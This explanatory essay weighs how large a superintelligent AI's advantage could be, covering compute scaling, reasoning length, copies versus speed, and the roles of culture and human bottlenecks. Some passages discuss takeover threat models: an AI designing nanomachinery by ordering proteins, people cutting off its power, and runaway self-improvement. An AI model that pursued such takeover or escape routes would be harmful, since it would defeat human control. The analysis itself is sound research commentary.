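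Ten times the computation adds 500 points, and a lead of 500 points means odds of about 18 to 1, so the odds of winning grow faster than the computation. The return diminishes steeply only when measured in points, since each further 500 points takes ten times as much computation as the last. *AlphaZero Neural Scaling and Zipf's Law* (2024) describes similar results for the games Connect Four and Pentago.

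Harder versions of Hex quickly use up extra computation. Perfect play took about seven times as much training each time the board grew by one row and one column. If that continued, the 11 by 11 board that many players use would take about 49 times as much as the 9 by 9 board.

Jones also found that training and search could substitute for each other. A player with ten times as much training needed only about a fifteenth as much search during play to perform equally well. For example, it could examine 10 positions before each move and match a less trained player that examined 150. Training has to prepare a player for every position it might meet, while search only has to deal with the current one.

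Whether to use more computation for training or for thinking longer depends on how often a task comes up. Training uses computation once, while search uses it at every move. Training therefore takes less computation overall for a task that a system will do a billion times, but thinking longer makes more sense for one that comes up once. Thinking longer may also be the only option for an unfamiliar task, because nobody could have trained the system for it specifically.

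### Longer reasoning in language models

Language models also benefit from longer thinking, but past a certain point, more thinking makes some models' answers worse. *When More Thinking Hurts* (2026) tested two open models on 60 problems from an American mathematics competition. Both models had 32 billion parameters, which is small by current standards. With 500 tokens of reasoning, they solved 28.2% and 24.8% of the problems. Their accuracy rose until about 12,000 tokens and then fell.

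These models often don't use the extra length to try new approaches. *Thinking Long, but Short* (2026) reports that longer reasoning eventually becomes unstable and repetitive. It also reviews earlier work in which models lengthened their reasoning mainly by revising what they had already written, often starting with "Wait". These revisions can replace a correct answer with a wrong one.

In stronger models, the gains depend on the kind of problem. *GIM* (2026) measured how much models improved with each higher thinking-time setting. Going from low to medium helped most with spatial and intuitive problems, where a model with a 50% chance of solving a typical problem would improve to about 60%. On problems about satisfying constraints, the same 50% chance would rise to only about 54%. GPT-5.4 Pro gained almost nothing from the highest setting over the one below it.

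Extra thinking is more useful when a model can test its ideas. A model that runs a program or submits a proof to a checker gets information it can't get by rereading its own reasoning. Memory can also reduce how much thinking a model needs. GPT-6 Astra needed much less reasoning effort on the ARC-AGI-3 games when the harness preserved its earlier conclusions.

### Eighty-four years in one

Suppose an adaptable system thinks as well as a skilled person but 20 times as fast. It never needs to rest, so it works 168 hours a week instead of a person's 40, or 4.2 times as many. In one year, it does 20 × 4.2 = 84 years of a person's thinking, and ten thousand copies do 840,000 years of it.

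A factor of 20 is cautious compared with Ngo's four million and not far from what current systems do. In the Navier–Stokes effort, about 10,000 agents wrote roughly 130 billion tokens in 88 hours, according to OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026). If all of them ran the whole time, each wrote about 41 tokens, or 30 words, a second, about twelve times as fast as a person talks. But writing speed is only a rough guide to thinking speed, because a person can have a good idea without putting it into words.

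A faster thinker still has to wait for the rest of the world. If *w* is the share of a project that consists of waiting and *s* is how many times faster the thinking goes, the whole project goes faster by a factor of

1 ÷ (*w* + (1 − *w*) ÷ *s*)

Computer scientists call this Amdahl's law. Suppose a team needs five years to develop a new battery, and spends one of them waiting for test batteries to age. The system could do the other four years of work in 17 days, but aging the batteries would still take a year, so the whole project would be only 4.8 times as fast.

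| Share of the project spent waiting | Speed-up with thinking 84 times as fast |
|---|---|
| None | 84 |
| 1% | 46 |
| 5% | 16 |
| 20% | 4.8 |
| 50% | 2.0 |

The waiting time isn't entirely fixed. A system with a year to think between experiments could plan them much better and might need fewer of them, or it could test many batteries at once if it had the equipment. But if the wait stays the same, even infinitely fast thinking could make the project at most five times as fast.

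Copies would help this project even less. Suppose that one of the four years of thinking consists of steps that each depend on the one before, while copies could divide up the other three. A single system would finish all the thinking in 17 days. With 10,000 copies, the divisible part would take minutes, but the dependent steps would still take more than four days. The copies would save about 13 days on a project that takes more than a year.

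For the same total amount of thinking, a faster system is usually more useful than more copies of it. *Superintelligence 5* points out that a person who worked ten times as fast would find a fact on the internet in a tenth of the time, while ten people searching separately would find it only a little sooner than one. Copies are much more useful when the work consists of separate jobs. Ten thousand copies could each develop a different product, or each try a different approach to a problem when only one has to succeed.

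### What happens when AI agents work together

*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) compared single agents with teams in 260 combinations of model, task and team structure. On a test of financial analysis, where agents could divide up the work, the best kind of team scored 80.8% higher than a single agent. On a planning test in which each step depended on the last, every kind of team scored 39% to 70% lower than a single agent.

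Teams have to summarise what they know in messages to each other, and the summaries lose information. A team can also spread a mistake. When agents worked independently and nobody checked their results, errors grew 17.2-fold, compared with 4.4-fold when a central agent checked the work. Kim and colleagues gave teams and single agents the same total computation, so each member of a team had less. The results show the drawbacks of dividing a fixed amount of computation, but they don't rule out gains from adding copies that each have their own.

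Those gains also shrink eventually. *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026) reviews studies in which performance levelled off or fell as the number of agents grew, because the agents duplicated each other's work and spent more effort on coordination. Copies of the same model are especially likely to duplicate work because they share the same knowledge and blind spots, and a trick that beats one copy of KataGo could beat all the others.

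The Navier–Stokes effort shows that large numbers of agents can still be very useful. OpenAI asked some groups of agents to prove that fluid motion always stays smooth and others to prove that it can break down, and encouraged them to try different approaches. Its staff also used an AI tool to collect the best insights from each group and pass them to the others. The agents sent 2.7 million messages, about one for every 48,000 tokens they wrote, so they probably did most of their thinking separately.

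The work still happened in stages. Nearly 100 agents first solved a related problem about fluids without viscosity in about 50 hours. OpenAI then moved many more agents to Navier–Stokes and gave them this solution to build on. If the larger team needed that solution to make progress, using the whole team from the start might not have saved much time.

Such an effort is expensive, but a large company can afford it. Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026) reports that OpenAI executives put the cost of solving the problem in the "millions of dollars". The agents wrote 300 billion tokens across all the problems they attempted, which the programmer Simon Willison calculated would cost $15 million at the public price of GPT-6 Astra. At that price, the tokens used on Navier–Stokes would cost about $6.5 million.

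### Whether computation can replace adaptability

With unlimited computation, a machine could solve any problem whose possible answers it can list and check, by trying each answer until one worked. This requires no insight into the problem, and the same short program could open a combination lock or find a mathematical proof.

Blind search can't find long answers, because the number of possible answers grows exponentially with length. An answer made of *n* yes-or-no choices has 2^*n* possibilities. A data centre that could check 10^20 answers a second would finish 66 choices in under a second, but 100 choices would take it about 400 years. A thousand such data centres could handle only ten more choices in the same time. A hundred yes-or-no choices specify only about a dozen characters of text, and almost any proof worth having is much longer than that. A proof checker such as Lean could confirm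 a correct proof of that length, but a blind search would not reach one.

Knowledge shortens a search far more effectively than extra hardware does. Suppose a problem involves 100 choices with two options each. If a system can work out 90 of them in advance, only 1,024 possibilities remain, and a phone can check those almost instantly. Each choice the system gets right in advance halves the search, which helps as much as doubling its computation. Adaptability is largely the ability to find such shortcuts in a problem that nobody has prepared the system for.

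In theory, enough computation could provide the shortcuts too. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) takes an idealised agent called AIXI as the theoretical limit of superintelligence. AIXI considers every program that could have produced what it has observed, gives more weight to shorter programs, and chooses the action with the highest expected reward. It would therefore learn from very little evidence, although nothing in its definition is specific to any task. But no real computer could run AIXI, because it would have to consider infinitely many programs.

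Search also needs a way to check answers. A computer can check a proof on its own, but a school can find out whether a new way of teaching reading works only by trying it on children for a year or more. An accurate simulation might help, but somebody would have to understand how children learn to read before building one.

Sotala describes an argument by Anderson and Lawrence that more intelligence eventually brings little benefit, because predicting further ahead in an unpredictable world requires exponentially more resources. Sotala replies that the existence of limits doesn't mean people are close to them. Both points hold for weather forecasting, where machines are far better than unaided people even though they can only forecast about two weeks ahead.

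More computation can replace some adaptability, but only for problems that are small or easy to check. It helps an adaptable system more, because the system can use it to explore the few possibilities that look promising.

### Whether a faster mind could be enough

The physicist David Deutsch thinks that no mind could be fundamentally better than a human one. In his book *The Beginning of Infinity*, he argues that people are universal explainers, able to understand anything that can be explained. *David Deutsch on Universal Explainers and AI* discusses his claim that a true AI would be a universal explainer too, and so would not differ from people in kind.

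On the Dwarkesh Podcast, Deutsch argued that machines would differ from people only in speed and memory. He said people could catch up in both, because engineers could in principle extend a brain with artificial parts that send the same signals as neurons do. If he is right, quality superintelligence is just speed superintelligence with more memory, and people could understand anything a machine could.

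One argument for this view comes from the theory of computation. Some machines are Turing-universal, meaning they can carry out any possible computation given enough time and memory. *The end of radical concept nativism* (2025) gives reasons to think that human minds are also Turing-universal. Turing based his machine on a person calculating with pencil and paper, and many people have mastered systems of rules that are provably universal, some with fewer than two dozen rules. A universal system can already run every program, so a better machine could not run any additional ones.

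But running a program is different from understanding it, which is also the weakness in Hassabis's comparison of brains with Turing machines. Explaining something requires finding the right idea. Deutsch holds that this ability is all or nothing. He may be right, but the universality of computation doesn't prove it, because a mind could be able to find many explanations but not others.

Time and memory also matter more than the argument suggests. Someone who did one operation every ten seconds would need about 300 million years to do what a computer performing 10^15 operations a second does in one second. In theory the two differ only in speed, but in practice the person could never finish. Memory limits are just as serious when an explanation has too many parts for a person to keep in mind at once, though people can often get around them by writing things down and inventing concepts that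 combine many parts into one.

Bostrom's case for quality superintelligence rests on a comparison with animals. Even with intensive training, other animals cannot learn much of what people learn easily, and we wouldn't expect a dog to understand algebra even if it thought a thousand times faster. Some ideas might be as far beyond people as algebra is beyond dogs. Deutsch would answer that people have crossed a threshold that dogs have not, and that there is no further threshold to cross.

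Nobody has settled this disagreement, partly because it is hard to name an idea that people could never understand. The mathematics of 2026 is slight evidence for Deutsch's view, since experts have followed some of the most important AI proofs and found familiar ideas in them. But those proofs came from systems that had learned mathematics from people, and a smarter system might produce ideas that are harder to follow. Even if Deutsch is right, people might need decades to understand something a machine had worked out in a week, and the machine's owners could use the result in the meantime.

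## How large the advantage of such a system would be

A lead of decades in one piece of research would be a large advantage, but only in research. People who expect a machine to be far ahead of humanity in nearly everything rely on something like this argument:

1. In most domains that matter, it is possible to do much better than the best people do.
2. People dominate other animals because they are more adaptable.
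3. A machine can have that adaptability together with the benefits of more computation.
4. The large margins that machines have reached in single tasks would carry over to open-ended ones, such as developing a drug or running a company.

If all four premises are true, the machine's advantage would be large and would extend across many kinds of tasks. Bostrom thought this breadth mattered most. In a passage that Chilson and Schwitzgebel quote, he expected software to overtake people at one specific task after another, but saw further and more profound issues only with machines general enough to replace people "across the board".

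### Room above the best people

People are very bad at some simple tasks. Multiplying two 1,000-digit numbers takes a few million simple steps, and a cheap phone can do more of these multiplications in a second than a person could in a lifetime, according to *We're Finding Out What Humans are Bad At* (Am I Stronger Yet?). Evolution never selected people for arithmetic, so there is no reason to expect their ability to be anywhere near the physical limit. The same is true of chess, mathematical proofs and most office work.

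The argument is weaker for skills people have always needed, such as predicting what others will do and persuading them. *AI as Normal Technology*, a 2025 paper by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, predicts that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting geopolitical events such as elections, particularly if the people work in teams and have simple automated tools. It makes the same prediction for persuading people to act against their own interests. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that some of the error in such tasks is irreducible. Calculating further makes a chess player better, but it cannot remove chance from an election, and they think good forecasters are already close to the limit.

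Sotala recounts that Philip Tetlock found experts no better at long-term political forecasts than untrained newspaper readers, and that the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein concluded such forecasting was impossible. They pointed out that the twentieth century would have been very different if the fertilised eggs that became Hitler, Stalin and Mao had been female.

But Tetlock's later tournaments, which asked about shorter periods, showed that most forecasters could do much better. The superforecasters predicted events 300 days away more accurately than the other participants predicted events 100 days away. Sotala accepts that prediction has limits but sees no reason to think people are close to them. People's mental simulations usually contain about three causes and six steps, probably because working memory cannot hold more.

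One professor predicted fairly accurately how Poland's economy would change after communism, using three causes (inflation, unemployment and foreign exchange). Less skilled forecasters named only two and did not simulate anything. The professor's main mistake was to overestimate how fast unemployment would rise, since the government closed fewer factories than it had said it would. Adding the government's caution to the model might have corrected this, and a computer model can include thousands of causes. More causes don't guarantee a better forecast, since somebody has to estimate the effect of each one, but even six or seven would be more than most people can manage.

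Scott Alexander tried to estimate how much room is left in Astral Codex Ten's *Does Forecasting Have Room At The Top?* (2026). On his scale, an average person scores 0, the best AI forecaster 30, professional superforecasters 35, the best human team 40 to 50, and a perfect forecaster 100. He made three guesses at the highest score an AI could reach:

- 56, if AI improves on the best people by as much as prediction markets improved on simple statistical models.
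- 65, if AI improves on the best team by as much as that team improved on ordinary superforecasters.
- 85, if people are as far from perfect forecasting as they are from perfect chess.

Alexander then translated these scores into probabilities. Suppose a prediction market gives an event a 50% chance, and it happens. On average, the three imagined AIs would have given it 54%, 56% and 62%.

Those gains are more useful than they look, because the averages include the times when a good forecaster leaned the wrong way. Suppose an AI moves each 50% question up or down by *d*, equally often, and its new probabilities are accurate. For events that happen, it will have leaned the right way in a share 0.5 + *d* of cases, so the average probability it gave them is

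(0.5 + *d*)² + (0.5 − *d*)² = 0.5 + 2*d*²

An average of 54% therefore means that *d* is about 0.14. The AI could divide the events that the market rates at 50% into those with a 64% chance and those with a 36% chance, and win 64 of every 100 even-money bets. With an average of 62%, it would win about 74. An investor or a government that makes thousands of decisions would value this advantage highly, even if the AI was often wrong.

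Alexander's figures are rough guesses, and he puts the chance that AI will go far beyond the best human forecasters at only about 70%. The best people are still ahead. *AI is not normal technology*, a May 2026 reply to Narayanan and Kapoor, cites a projection by the Forecasting Research Institute that language models will match superforecasters by mid-2027. Matching them would not refute Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction, which is that AI will not become meaningfully better than trained people.

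On persuasion, the same reply cites a 2025 study in which GPT-4 was usually more persuasive than people in one-on-one debates when it had personal information about its opponents. That counts against the idea that people are near the general limit of persuasion. However, changing someone's mind in a debate is much easier than getting them to hand over their savings, which is closer to what Narayanan and Kapoor had in mind. A commenter at AI Snake Oil, their newsletter, argues that people notice attempts to influence them and change how they respond. But this makes persuasion harder for people and machines alike, so it does not explain why a machine could not be better at it than a person.

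Such a system may have more room to outperform humans in professions where even experienced people judge badly. Sotala reproduces a list of these that includes court judges, parole officers, personnel selectors and stockbrokers. The list of those who judge well includes weather forecasters, accountants and chess masters. One difference is feedback. A weather forecaster finds out the next day whether it rained, but a personnel selector rarely learns how the rejected applicants would have done. A machine with records of a million careers could make up for some of that missing experience. It could do much less for stockbrokers if share prices are unpredictable.

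So the first premise is clearly true of calculation, chess and mathematics, and probably true of many kinds of professional judgement. In forecasting and persuasion, there may be only a little room to improve on human performance.

### Brains or culture

Chimpanzees have hands and complex social lives, and their brains are about a quarter to a third the size of ours. Yet their survival as a species depends largely on what people decide to do with the chimpanzees' forests.

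Yudkowsky attributes the difference to general intelligence. Bees build hives and beavers build dams by instinct, but a person can look at both and design a dam with a honeycomb structure. People have no instinct for spaceflight, so they must land probes on Mars using abilities that evolved for other purposes. *Understanding Human Intelligence through Human Limitations* (2020) mentions the related idea that people fill a "cognitive niche", in which they use their minds to get around other species' biological defences. A hunter can invent a new trap in an afternoon, while deer take thousands of generations to evolve to run faster.

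Human brains are only three or four times as large as chimpanzee brains, so a machine somewhat more adaptable than people might be as far ahead of us as we are of chimpanzees. The comparison supports this conclusion only if our advantage over chimpanzees came from our individual brains.

Ngo offered another explanation in a 2021 exchange with Yudkowsky. He doubts that the basic workings of the brain changed much after our ancestors split from those of chimpanzees, because the brains are so similar and the time was so short. He thinks chimpanzees have a fair amount of general intelligence, but evolution did not direct it towards technology. They had no accumulated culture to learn from, so a chimpanzee gained little from being good at learning it. Culture accumulates only if each generation copies the previous one accurately enough.

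A simple model shows how much accurate copying can matter. Suppose each generation invents five useful techniques and passes on a fraction *f* of everything it knows. The number of techniques *N* stops growing when *N* = *fN* + 5, which gives *N* = 5 ÷ (1 − *f*). A species that passes on half of what it knows ends up with 10 techniques, one that passes on 90% ends up with 50, and one that passes on 99% ends up with 500, although all three species are equally inventive.

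History supports Ngo's emphasis on culture. People 50,000 years ago had brains much like ours, but no writing, cities or metal tools. A person who grew up today without any teaching would not invent them either. But a chimpanzee raised among people does not learn to read, so the ability to absorb culture also depends on the brain.

The second premise is true, because learning quickly from others is a form of adaptability. But it omits the thousands of years and billions of people it took to turn adaptability into power, and a single person with no culture to draw on would not dominate anything.

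Ngo concludes that AI cannot repeat the jump our ancestors made. They gained so much because they went from almost no culture to a growing one, whereas language models learn from human culture from the start. A machine slightly better at learning than we are would learn from the same culture we do.

Carl Shulman, another participant in the exchange, replied that machines might develop a kind of "super-culture" that people cannot have. A surgeon needs years to teach her skills to one student. If a model could learn an operation, its owners could copy its parameters and have a thousand equally skilled surgeons the next day. In the simple model, *f* would be almost 1. Current models would benefit less from copying because they do not keep learning on the job.

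Yudkowsky (2013), in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, uses the fossil record to argue that each gain in intelligence was not far harder than the last. If it had been, evolution should have taken much longer to get from *Homo erectus* to *Homo sapiens* than from *Australopithecus* to *Homo erectus*, but it did not need ten times as long. Yudkowsky calls this version of the argument heavily oversimplified. It also assumes that better brains produced the gains in ability. If culture produced many of them, the fossils are weaker evidence of how much a better brain is worth.

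### Hard problems stay hard

Brains are physical objects, so there is no obvious reason why a machine could not be as adaptable as a person. GPT-6 Astra already learns simple games in fewer actions than most people need, though it cannot yet learn a job over several months as an employee does. Computation is easier to get than adaptability, because a company can buy it. The more serious doubt about the third premise is whether more computation would help enough.

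Such a system might have very little advantage, because many problems become exponentially harder as they grow. Yudkowsky calls this outcome an "intelligence fizzle". If a machine puts *w* units of work into improving itself, it might gain only log(*w*). A million units of work would yield a gain of 6 (using base-10 logarithms), and reinvesting that 6 would raise the total only to log(1,000,006), or about 6.000003. In this scenario, a million copies of the mathematician John von Neumann would accomplish only slightly more than one. They would also accomplish less than the real von Neumann did, because earlier scientists have already made the easier discoveries.

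This objection shows that a machine with a million times as much computation would not be a million times as capable. But hard problems are hard for people too, and the machine only has to do better than people to have an advantage over them. Neither Stockfish nor Carlsen can play perfect chess, yet Stockfish would win almost every game between them.

An imperfect answer is often good enough. A delivery driver with 50 stops could visit them in about 3 × 10^64 different orders, too many for any computer to check. Ordinary software still finds an excellent route within seconds, because nearby stops usually belong together and it takes advantage of this. A person with a map would take much longer and would probably find a worse route.

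### Kicking the computer off the table

Deep Blue beat Kasparov under the rules of chess. Yudkowsky imagines a contest in which Kasparov could have won by any means, including kicking the computer off the table. Deep Blue examined only chess positions, so its search could not have included the kick, and it had no way to prevent it.

A system with broad abilities therefore beats one with greater skill at a single task once the contest is no longer restricted to that task. Similarly, a tiger can easily kill an unarmed person in a pit, but it cannot defend itself against one who comes back with a tank or poisoned meat.

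The thought experiment supports only part of the fourth premise. It shows that a system needs breadth to win when anything is allowed, but not that great skill at one thing carries over to others. Kasparov's kick took no skill at chess, but it did require a body and being in the room. A machine that was far better than people at planning would still need some way to act, and people could also use the open rules against it, for example by cutting off its power. To be safe from that, it would have to be better than people at open-ended conflict as well as at the games and proofs where we can measure its skill.

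Open-ended work usually has many parts, and a single weak one can cancel out strength in the others. Suppose a project has 20 parts and fails if any of them fails. An expert who has a 95% chance of getting each part right will complete the project 36% of the time. A machine that gets 19 of the parts right 99% of the time, but the last only 30% of the time, will complete it 25% of the time.

If the machine improves its weak part to the expert's 95%, its overall success rate rises to 78%. It is then more than twice as likely to succeed as the expert, although it is no more than four percentage points better on any part. Shulman similarly suggested that reducing the error rate per step might bring disproportionate gains in programming, engineering, management and persuasion. Small advantages on each part can therefore produce a large overall advantage in open-ended work, as long as the machine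 has no serious weaknesses.

A machine could succeed in mathematics and still have such weaknesses. Yudkowsky, who expects advanced AI to destroy humanity, said in 2021 that he was "pretty fine" with an AI proving the Riemann hypothesis before that happened, but not with one designing nanomachinery (machines on the scale of molecules). In his example, proteins would build tiny factories, which would then build the machines. He called the two tasks "legitimately different orders of problem" and added that only the second offered a way to change the course of history.

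Alpöge and Claude proved the Riemann hypothesis in November 2026, and AI has not taken over the world, which fits his remark. A mathematician or a machine can check a proof on a computer, but the designer of a molecular factory has to predict how a huge number of jostling molecules will behave, and may discover a mistake only after a laboratory has made the parts. In a 2013 paper, Yudkowsky imagines an AI ordering custom proteins by email from laboratories that deliver within 72 hours. At three days each, a hundred rounds of trial and error would still take most of a year.

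Ngo expected in the same exchange that AI would become superhuman at proving theorems, at programming and at many office jobs while it was still far from fully general. AI's mathematical results in 2026 also fit his view. They show that a general model can reach the highest human level in a very difficult field, but they give little evidence of how such a model would do where nobody can check its work quickly.

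### What limits a very intelligent system

In *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), Anthropic's CEO Dario Amodei suggests thinking about this advantage in terms of the "marginal returns to intelligence", or how much being smarter helps with a given task, and how soon. The idea comes from economics, where the marginal return to a worker or machine is how much an extra one adds to production when everything else stays the same. For example, an air force that has run out of planes gains nothing by hiring more pilots.

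The size of the advantage depends on how easily intelligence can substitute for other things. Suppose the output of some activity is proportional to *I*^*a*, where *I* is the amount of intelligence and everything else stays fixed. A hundred times as much intelligence then gives ten times the output if *a* is 0.5, but only about 1.6 times if *a* is 0.1. The extreme case is an air force without planes, where *a* is 0 because no amount of intelligence can replace the planes.

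Amodei lists five factors that could hold back even a very intelligent system, and he expects intelligence to find ways around some of them eventually:

| Limiting factor | Example | What might help in the long run |
|---|---|---|
| Speed of the outside world | Cells and animals grow at their own pace | Experiments that do not need live animals |
| Need for data | Physicists cannot choose between theories without more collisions | A larger particle accelerator |
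| Intrinsic complexity | Three bodies in orbit around one another move chaotically | Very little |
| Constraints from humans | Laws on clinical trials, and people's habits | Better trial systems, or science that needs fewer trials |
| Physical laws | Nothing travels faster than light | Nothing |

He rejects both the view that superintelligence would transform the world within days and the view that it would hardly matter. He expects a great deal from it in biology. Major discoveries such as the gene-editing technique CRISPR come about once a year and, he estimates, account for more than half of all progress in the field. He thinks they could come ten times as often if there were many more talented researchers. If they account for exactly half of progress and the rest continues at its old rate, biology would advance 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 = 5.5 times as fast.

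His main evidence is that the same few people often make several of these discoveries, and that many could have come sooner. Biologists had known about CRISPR in bacteria since the 1980s, but took another 25 years to turn it into a tool for editing genes. This suggests ideas were in short supply, though missed opportunities are easier to see afterwards. The researchers who keep succeeding may also have had better laboratories and more money.

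Some critics think Amodei expects too much progress from AI, while others think he may expect too little. In Marginal Revolution's *Dario Amodei on AI and the optimistic scenario* (2024), an economist writes that human imperfections, institutions and laws will slow progress more than Amodei expects. In *Dario Amodei Machines of Loving Grace*, a reader responding to the essay asks how anyone could be confident that most of these bottlenecks can't be sped up or avoided, especially if AI goes far beyond the level Amodei describes. The AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* similarly argues against Narayanan and Kapoor's view that AI progress has strict speed limits.

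People have often found shortcuts that nobody expected, but a shortcut usually needs testing. To find out whether a drug prevents dementia over ten years, researchers have to wait ten years, unless they find an early sign in the blood that predicts the disease. They would then need old blood samples and decades of medical records to show that the sign was reliable. An AI could do this quickly if the samples existed, but otherwise it would have to wait. So the advantage would vary greatly from one field to another, and would probably be largest at first in work that needs only a computer, such as writing software.

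### Which people to compare with

A machine that is far more capable than one person may not be more capable than everyone together. People also use machines, so a general system playing chess would have to compete with anyone who has Stockfish.

Humanity knows far more than any of its members. Shulman gives the example of ASML, the company that makes the most advanced machines for printing computer chips. One of these machines has more than 100,000 parts, many of them unique, and much of the knowledge of how to make them exists only in the heads and habits of the people who do it. Shulman guessed that if ASML and its suppliers disappeared, the rest of the world would need between two and ten years to replace them. An AI system would have to learn all of this to make its own chips without human help.

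A system can be better than every individual at nearly every task and still depend on billions of people for its chips and electricity. But it could also use the same specialised tools that people use, hire people, and run many copies of itself.

Narayanan and Kapoor go further and deny that AI is, in any useful sense, more intelligent than people who use AI. They think we should measure power, meaning the ability to change one's environment, rather than intelligence. People have always used tools to increase their power, and Narayanan and Kapoor see AI as another tool.

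*AI is not normal technology* objects that this is true by definition. If "people" means people with AI, every improvement in AI counts as an improvement in people, and no AI could ever get ahead. After losing to Deep Blue at chess, Kasparov promoted a form of the game in which people play together with computers, and he argued for years that such teams were stronger than any computer alone. By about 2013, according to the reply, the person no longer added anything.

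A fairer comparison would score the person alone, the AI alone, and the two together. If the person scores 40 on some task, the AI 70 and the pair 85, the person still adds 15 points to the AI's score. If the pair also scores 70, "people with AI" match the AI only because the AI does all the work. People then no longer have an advantage of their own, though they can share the AI's for as long as they control it.

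The right baseline depends on the question. To find out whether machines are more intelligent than people, one should compare them with people who have no AI. An employer considering replacing a worker should compare the AI alone with the AI and the worker together. For questions about power, the baseline is humanity with all its tools and institutions, which is much harder to beat than a lone expert.

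### Three sizes of advantage

People who speak of superintelligence may have very different advantages in mind:

| Advantage | What the system can do | What has to be true |
|---|---|---|
| A better expert | Somewhat better work than the best specialist in most fields | There is a little room above people, and a machine can be as adaptable as they are |
| A fast nation of experts | Work as good as the best people's, but much faster and in millions of copies | A machine can be that adaptable, and extra computation helps with open-ended work |
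| A gap like that between people and chimpanzees | Things that people could not do or understand in any amount of time | All four premises, the first two in a strong form |

A better expert would be very valuable, but it would fit into the world fairly easily. A hospital that had one would diagnose more patients correctly, and other hospitals could buy the same system. The case for an advantage of this size does not rely on how people came to dominate chimpanzees. The system would also need only enough breadth to do an expert's whole job, including the parts that are hard to measure.

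The fast nation is close to what Amodei calls a "country of geniuses in a datacenter". He imagines millions of copies that work 10 to 100 times as fast as people and are smarter than Nobel Prize winners in most fields. One million copies at ten times human speed would do as much thinking as ten million people. They could have a very large advantage even if no copy was better than the best human experts. This could be true even if Narayanan and Kapoor are right about forecasting and persuasion. The advantage would be smaller wherever the work has to wait for experiments, data or permission.

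An advantage as large as the one people have over chimpanzees would require two further conditions. First, there would have to be a great deal of room to outperform people in the domains that decide who has power, including ones where success depends on predicting or persuading others. Second, either the gap between people and chimpanzees would have to come mainly from better brains, or machines would need a new kind of culture that gave them a second jump. If Ngo is right that the gap came mainly from culture, and Shulman is wrong about super-culture, the comparison with chimpanzees gives no reason to expect such a large advantage, though a smaller one, like that of a better expert or a fast nation, would still be possible.

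Machines might also gain a large advantage by improving themselves. Suppose each improvement in an AI's design enables it to find *k* more of the same size. If *k* is less than 1, the total gain is 1 + *k* + *k*² + … = 1 ÷ (1 − *k*) times the original gain. With *k* = 0.5, self-improvement doubles the original gain and then stops, and with *k* = 0.9 it multiplies the gain by ten. If *k* is 1 or more, the improvements continue until something else stops them, such as a shortage of chips.

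Yudkowsky compares this to the first nuclear reactor, where *k* was the average number of new neutrons that each neutron led to. At 1.0006, the reaction doubled every two minutes. The physicist Enrico Fermi could control it because he understood neutrons well enough to calculate in advance when the reaction would become self-sustaining. Nobody can yet do a similar calculation for AI. Its *k* might fall as the easy improvements run out, or rise as the machines get better at finding new ones.
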